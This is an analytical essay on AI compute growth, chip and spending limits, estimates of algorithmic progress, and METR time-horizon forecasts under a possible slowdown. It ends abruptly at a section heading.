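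Wei expects supply and demand to balance eventually, because companies "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year", but he has given no firm date. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes two years, and if the conversion takes that long, it could ease the shortage by about 2028. Epoch estimates that a new advanced factory takes four to five years, so plants begun in 2026 would not help much until 2030 or 2031.

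So far the shortage has not caused a hardware slowdown. Demand is growing faster than supply, but supply is still growing 2.5-fold a year. The shortage limits how much growth could accelerate and makes it harder for any one developer to grow faster than the industry.

### The argument from lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. It estimated that lead time, the delay between planning a project and using the result, rises with the size of the investment.

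| Main constraint | One developer's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

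From the first row to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. The analysis is not quite consistent about this figure, which is eight months in its caveats, and possibly as few as four months.

Epoch applied the estimate to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected it around 2035.

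The size of this delay depends on how investors behave. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold increases, so lead times would lengthen by about 1.8 years. If investors ordered everything in advance, the cluster would arrive only about that much later, around 2032. Epoch gets a five-year delay by assuming that investors would build in steps, waiting for the returns from each before paying for the next. It reasonably expects such caution because investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024.

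Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In November 2026, Epoch's *AI scaling* put yearly growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. All of these rates are higher than the 2.2-fold growth from which Epoch had expected a decline.

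Epoch's later data on single sites also changed the date for one of its own examples, Hyperion, to the start of 2028. That is about three years after work began and roughly two years earlier than projected in the 2025 analysis.

The forecast could still be right, because it has the slowdown building gradually towards 2035. Advanced chip factories still take years to build, and the current wafer shortage is the problem described in the last row of the table. The assumption that investors would wait has been wrong so far. Cloud companies and TSMC are building for the demand they expect, which can keep growth high for as long as they are willing to pay.

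### The arithmetic of slower growth

*Slowdown After 2028* works out what would happen if they stopped. In 2022, GPT-4's training system could do 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The post projects 1.5 × 10²² for the largest system of 2028, about 2,000 times as many, which means growing by a factor of 3.55 a year for six years.

Most of this growth comes from money. The post estimates that the cost of the largest system has been rising 2.35-fold a year, which would bring it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It regards the first figure as barely plausible and the second as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, only performance per dollar is left, and the post assumes that this grows 1.4-fold a year. The number of years needed to grow 2,000-fold again is then

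> log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6

so developers would not match the increase of 2022–2028 until about 2050. The post adds that the second increase would be worth less, because developers would have run out of new natural text to train on.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate.

| Growth per year | What it represents | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| ×5 | Training compute of the largest language models since 2020 | 4.7 |
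| ×3.55 | Largest training systems, 2022–2028 | 6.0 |
| ×2.5 | AI chip sales since 2024 | 8.3 |
| ×1.7 | Spending keeps growing, chips stop improving | 14.3 |
| ×1.56 | A commenter's estimate for the slower period | 17.1 |
| ×1.49 | Flat spending, performance per dollar as in 2023–2025 | 19.1 |
| ×1.4 | Flat spending, the post's assumption | 22.6 |

The commenter who proposed 1.56 multiplied two annual growth rates. Chip production might still grow 1.3-fold a year after investment slowed, and the speed of each square millimetre of silicon might grow 1.2-fold. A participant defending the original figure replied that if cost limits a single system, more wafers do not make that system cheaper, and that removing Nvidia's margin would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years. The reply seems right about the largest single system, but the commenter's method is better suited to estimating the world's total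 supply.

Epoch's newer estimate of performance per dollar suggests that 1.4 is a little low, but it covers only three years and includes the unusually large jump to Blackwell. With either figure, the slower period would last roughly three to four times as long as the six years of fast growth.

### Which slowdown, and when

Several limits are likely to take effect at different times. The limit on the length of training runs probably comes first, around 2027, although Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, fivefold growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up some of the difference by using more chips, if they can get them.

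The next limit is the industry's total output. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch's analysis of frontier labs estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20%, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, and they have about 80% within five years. If the world's compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, they would reach that share in about three years, by the spring of 2029. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's.

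Money will probably be the tightest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three more years of 70% growth would bring it to about $4.9 trillion in 2029. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing or savings. That growth could continue if AI sharply accelerated the economy, and Anthropic's annualised revenue did grow from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Without such an acceleration, spending should level off between 2028 and 2030.

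Most likely, therefore, a supply shortage will limit growth until at least 2028, and then spending will level off. Training compute would grow perhaps 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year by about 2030, instead of fivefold. Chip stagnation looks unlikely before 2030 and becomes harder to rule out afterwards. Industry data can't show whether governments will impose a limit.

A slowdown caused by lack of money could end more suddenly than one caused by a chip shortage, which matters for safety. During a shortage, production can rise only as fast as companies can build factories. If investors lose confidence instead, factories stand partly idle, and production could recover quickly once the money returned. A commercial breakthrough after several years of low investment might then bring a sudden increase in compute.

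## Measurements of algorithmic progress: what would go on if chips stood still?

If training compute grows only 1.5- to 2.5-fold a year by around 2030, AI progress will depend more on better methods and data. In most published estimates, better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. But compute was growing fast in the years those estimates cover, and part of the measured gain would not have appeared without that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, a two- to threefold gain each year seems more likely, at least at first. Developers copying what others have already achieved would probably slow down least.

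### Frontier progress and catching up

"Algorithmic progress" covers two things that bear on different risks, which Scher (2025) separates in *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability somebody has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the amount by which better methods raise the best capability available, for a given growth in compute.

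Frontier progress affects when a dangerous capability first appears, while catch-up progress affects how soon many other organisations, or eventually a terrorist group, could train a model that has it.

Catching up is probably faster, partly because followers know that the result is possible. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation does little for the leader because, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones.

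### Lines through the cheapest models

The simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a capability level and record the least compute anyone has needed to reach it by each date. On a graph of compute against time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the slope of a line through the record-setting models gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how it works. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months compounds to

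> 10^(12 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 40

so the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year.

Scher drew such lines for a dozen capability levels, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher measured capability as a model's average score on ten benchmarks and took the compute figures from Epoch AI. The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60.

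The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is plainly fragile. The level with the steepest slope starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch's estimates. The difference reflects an existing gap in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week of progress in methods.

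In the comments on the post, a critic blamed the high result on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which both used a great deal of compute. Scher removed both models, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The smaller Qwen model, for example, costs more to run than the larger one because it writes much more.

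Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast for the following year implied about 13-fold, so their estimates were closer than their argument suggests.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models at once and tries to separate the effect of compute from the effect of everything else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

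> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data.

To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used one recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have needed

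> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it, so algorithmic progress was sixfold a year.

A small change in k greatly changes the estimated rate of progress. Using Llama 2, k is 0.20 and progress is about fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and progress is about twentyfold a year. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of this kind, produced the best-known estimate. It measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in two standard collections. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, growth in compute and training data still accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement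 in performance. Epoch AI also warns that the contributions of better methods and more compute are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

### When some companies are better than others

Differences in skill between companies can bias both methods. Suppose two companies train models in the same year and get the same score, but one uses ten times as much compute because its training techniques are worse. A statistical model that treats their techniques as equally good will estimate that compute has almost no effect. It will then attribute nearly all improvement over the years to better techniques, so its estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. If the companies with the most compute also have the best techniques, the estimate will be too low.

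Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) makes this argument against the 2024 study. Its first-pass calculation implies that the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold. If that correction applied in full, the compute needed would have halved every six years instead of every eight months.

That seems too extreme to be the whole truth. The Rosetta Stone method avoids part of the problem by estimating k within one recipe at a time, and it still finds rapid progress. But it estimates k from only twelve Llama models, so its result is not conclusive. Anson Ho, a co-author of both studies, called Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier study.

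### Falling prices

The price of running a model gives a separate check, since it does not depend on guesses about training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of computing. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

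Prices per token (a word or piece of a word) have fallen faster, by a median of 37-fold a year in Scher's data, but that figure is misleading because newer models use more tokens to answer the same question.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that distillation explains most of the threefold fall. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and reach performance that once required a bigger model. If that is right, falling prices are mainly evidence that small models are catching up with what larger models could already do.

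| Estimate | Period | What became cheaper | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Training a model to predict text | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Training for benchmark capability | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catching up with a benchmark score | 16–60, overall guess 20 | 2–200 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Running a model, after adjustments | 3 | 1.7–31 by level, before adjustments |
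| Anson Ho, 2026 | Best guess from existing work | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

Anson Ho's figure is a personal judgement with an 80% interval. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that such different approaches would all indicate rapid progress by coincidence. He widened the 2024 study's range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold after an update to its data.

None of these figures says what would happen if compute stopped growing, because it was growing throughout.

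### Experiments on where the gains came from

The 2024 study implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to individual inventions.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers put one old component back into a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs. The model was a tiny Transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since about 2018, with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A newer way of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient. Doing normalization, the step that keeps the network's numbers in a stable range, at an earlier point gave 87%, and simplifying it gave 9%. A newer activation function gave 17%, and changes to the learning-rate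 schedule gave less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes suggests that together they should have made training 3.4 times more efficient, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

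Together, the inventions tested in the ablations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimated from other papers that inventions they had not tested added less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then tested whether some inventions help more at larger scale by training Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

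The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. The researchers fitted each one's prediction error, less an unavoidable minimum of 1.9, to a power law:

> error − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

In a revised version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute cuts the avoidable error by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. To match the Transformer's 19% cut, an LSTM needs about 24 times more compute (10^(0.093/0.067)). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, which fits the two measurements fairly well.

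The other strongly scale-dependent innovation corrected Kaplan scaling, the 2020 advice from OpenAI researchers that developers with more compute should mostly build bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase training data just as fast as model size. The two recipes do almost equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the Chinchilla recipe is nearly ten times as efficient at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

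Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier for 2025. That is a trend for notable models in general, well below the largest training runs. Relative to an LSTM, the total gain at that scale was 21,400-fold:

> 846 (LSTM to Transformer) × about 10 (Chinchilla) × about 2.5 (everything else)

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gain. For the period up to 2023, the calculation gives a 6,930-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

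### Progress that exists only on paper

If this account is right, the usual way of measuring progress is misleading. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute, their methods would seem to get better every year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no gain against an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the apparent gain over the LSTM would grow about 63% a year at recent rates of compute growth.

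Switching to Chinchilla's advice would also bring no improvement now, because no serious developer still follows the old advice. By the paper's formula, a developer who did would gain roughly 100-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP by switching.

The apparent 63% depends entirely on compute growing 4.2-fold a year. The same curve would give about 27% if compute only doubled each year, and nothing if compute stood still. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025 would have cut the gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, or from about 3.5-fold a year to 1.9-fold.

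Even the lower figure comes mostly from the switch to the Transformer. Without it, the gain over eight years is less than threefold. A developer limited to a fixed amount of compute could not count on another discovery as large as the Transformer.

Forethought adds that scale makes good methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of the 1,000 expected from a well-built one. At small scale, the advantage might be hard to distinguish from the gains from careful tuning. But developers may still have many good methods to find at the scale they have already reached.

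### How far to trust the extrapolation

Anson Ho thinks scale-dependence is important but says the study involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the claim concerns 10²³ FLOP. The relationship between efficiency and scale might change with scale. The team had little choice but to extrapolate, since its final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips.

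The revised version of the paper puts the total gain up to 2023 at 3,360-fold, but the paper's sensitivity test shows that this estimate is uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves tied to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. More than half of the gain depends on scale in every case, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total.

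A less obvious weakness is that the researchers may not have used the best settings for the LSTM. The field has spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long believed that an older training procedure was far worse than the standard one for Transformers, until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap. Earlier studies of scaling also disagree: one study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, while a study that combined the two designs found little difference.

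However, the paper may understate how much other gains depend on scale. It treats mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one with an estimate of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### The case for better data

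The rival explanation is that developers improved their training data. Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If training efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased about a million times over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The data changed far more, as developers moved from nearly raw web pages to filtered text, text generated by other models, and examples that paid experts produce for particular tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data.

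*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a direct test of how data and model recipes each affect training efficiency. The experimenters took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, and switching recipes over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient.

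That is 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold from recipes. Together they gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the two gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. So the experiment supports the claim that data mattered more than recipes, but the progress it measured was much slower than most of the estimates in the table.

Scale could explain part of the difference. Some of the newer components in those recipes are meant to keep very large training runs stable, so they don't help small ones. Careful filtering, on the other hand, may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text and do worse when trained on the same good text many times. The experiment also left out synthetic and expert-written data, where much of the recent spending has gone.

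As further evidence, Anson Ho noted in early 2026 that frontier capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that, but scale-dependent methods cannot easily do so. He concludes that each explanation accounts for only part of the numbers.

### What would continue on a fixed stock of chips

Several comparisons come close to holding compute constant, or at least avoid crediting methods with the effects of scale.

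| Comparison | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, leaving out the switch to the Transformer | about ×1.13 | 19 years |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, recipes alone | ×1.24 | 11 years |
| The same experiment, recipes and data | ×1.57 | 5 years |
| GPT-2 against nanochat, after removing cheaper hardware | about ×1.9 | 3.5 years |
| GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b | ×2 to ×5 | 1.4–3.3 years |
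| Anson Ho's best guess, with compute growing | ×10 | 1 year |

Nanochat is a small model that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from using the chips more efficiently. Only the total is measured, and the post's author admits to having no experience training language models, but the split is plausible.

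The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is probably the most useful, because OpenAI trained both with about the same compute and at a much larger scale than the experiments. Both are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't explain the difference between them. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, and Anson Ho estimates from this that algorithmic progress is two- to fivefold a year. That estimate may be too high for a hardware stall, since OpenAI could have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model.

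If scale explains most past progress, a hardware slowdown would also eliminate much of algorithmic progress, and the forecasts in which both slow together are roughly right. If data and many small improvements explain it, algorithmic progress would continue at perhaps half its usual speed or better. The comparisons above suggest something in between. Algorithmic progress of two- or threefold a year looks reasonable for the first years of a stall, though less is a real possibility.

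The rate would probably fall after that. The public text collections in the experiment are mostly selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. They can still buy new data without buying chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limits on data would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. But generating synthetic data and testing which data works both take compute, so a shortage of chips would also limit a developer's work on data.

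These comparisons provide little evidence about reasoning training, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes. Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models made a one-off gain on some benchmarks equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. Forethought suspects that this method also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from solving them, and small models improve less before they level off. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. If the gain depends on scale, a stall at today's level of compute would preserve existing benefits, since current models are large enough, but might delay the next method of this kind.

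### A stalled frontier and faster followers

Catching up would be less affected. If a capability first needed 10²⁶ FLOP, then at Scher's 20-fold a year, followers could reproduce it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10²³ after two. At twofold a year, the low end of Scher's range, they would still need 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. Normally the leaders have moved on by then, but if they had stalled for lack of compute, the followers would reach the frontier itself.

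Distillation makes this more likely because the strong model that followers need as a teacher already exists. A developer could make copying harder by restricting access to its best models, but followers would still know which results were possible and might learn some of the methods.

Judging by the price data, catching up also seems to slow down eventually. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of the highest level of performance on a set of hard science questions fell 31-fold a year, and the cost of the lowest level only 1.7-fold. A new capability may get cheaper quickly at first, while there is a lot of waste to remove, and more slowly later. If so, a long stall would give followers a few years of rapid gains and then much smaller ones. The stall would have delayed new dangers, but by then several more organisations could have models as capable, and as dangerous, as the leaders'.

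## Forecasting models: how much time would slower compute growth buy?

If compute growth slows around 2028, AI systems might first manage month-long software tasks in 2033 rather than 2029. That forecast assumes better methods come only from running experiments on chips. If AI systems do the research themselves, the delay would probably be about half as long, and possibly close to zero.

### Measuring capability in hours

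The forecast is about the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier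 AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours from somebody who knows the project.

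### From compute to task length

Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues link this trend to compute with two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, through some unknown function F:

> time horizon = F(methods × training compute)

In the second, experiments improve methods, but improvement gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas:

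> yearly growth rate of methods ∝ (experiment compute)^λ ÷ (methods)^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. If methods lag behind, the fraction grows and progress speeds up. If methods run ahead, the fraction shrinks and progress slows down. Methods therefore settle at the rate that keeps the fraction constant:

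> growth of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute

Growth here is logarithmic, which amounts to counting doublings per year. Putting the two equations together gives

> growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers always divide their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both terms in the brackets grow at the same rate. Halving that rate then halves the growth of the time horizon.

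The result holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates, which would be a coincidence if γ had been changing. This evidence is weaker than it looks in the algebra, because research staff and investment also grew over the same years, and we can't tell from two steady trends which input was responsible. The claim that compute causes the growth comes from the second equation, where experiment compute is the only input.

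### A test on two model families

An easy way to check part of the theory is to plot time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, for families of models built with the same methods at different sizes. If γ is constant, each family should form a straight line, and the slope should be the same for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this on two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one shared slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each pairing of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those intercepts.

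The points levelled off slightly at the top. Meta had trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest model had too little text for its size and wasted some compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is decent support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families and doesn't test the second equation. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted slightly better than the straight line, at 97.2%. If returns do diminish this way, a slowdown would cause longer delays than the main forecast shows.

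### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues modeled the slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Performance per dollar keeps improving, so the slowdown comes only from spending, and chip stagnation would lengthen the delays further.

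The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years, or by seven if returns diminish as in the flattening curve. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing fast.

The pattern matters more for safety than these dates do. A slowdown that begins in 2028 does little to delay abilities that models will have by then. It delays later abilities, and the further away they are, the longer the delay.

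### What has happened since

AI has improved faster than the trend the forecast started from. A seven-month doubling time would have raised the frontier from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to a little over four hours by February 2026. That month, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the old trend. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

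The post *METR time horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. If they double every four months, or grow eightfold a year, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach one month of work (about 167 hours) in spring 2027. The slowdown in the forecast begins after that, so it would not delay this milestone.

The acceleration also counts against the theory. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to 2024, in both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. It coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the reinforcement learning used to train them. If progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, it isn't simply proportional to compute growth. The best defence of the theory is that reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of training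 compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. They can't do so indefinitely, and *METR time horizons* expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable fraction of compute.

By late 2026 there was little sign of this. METR extended its task suite that November, and its main finding was that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models remained weak on some of the new tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

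*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found. The forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks on METR's suite is therefore probably earlier than the date when AI could do a month of somebody's actual job.

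### A catalogue of innovations

Many past innovations didn't need a lot of compute, contrary to what we would expect if better methods needed ever more experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. He separately recorded the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second, where one H100 does about 1,000.

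| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware, trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into reusable pieces of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | The standard design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies normalization | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over many chips to save memory | negligible | 50,000 |
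| FlashAttention (2022) | Does part of a Transformer's arithmetic faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

Eight H100s running at a third of their top speed could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about four hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these, like ZeRO, still needed many chips for a short time.

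Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. Limiting each project to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and look for methods that work with little compute.

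However, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue covers only successful, published experiments, leaving out failures, later work showing that a method still helped at large scale, and whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept secret. It also counts every innovation equally. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the invention of the Transformer, but most of the Transformer's measured advantage appears at scales far above that cap.

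### How both results can hold

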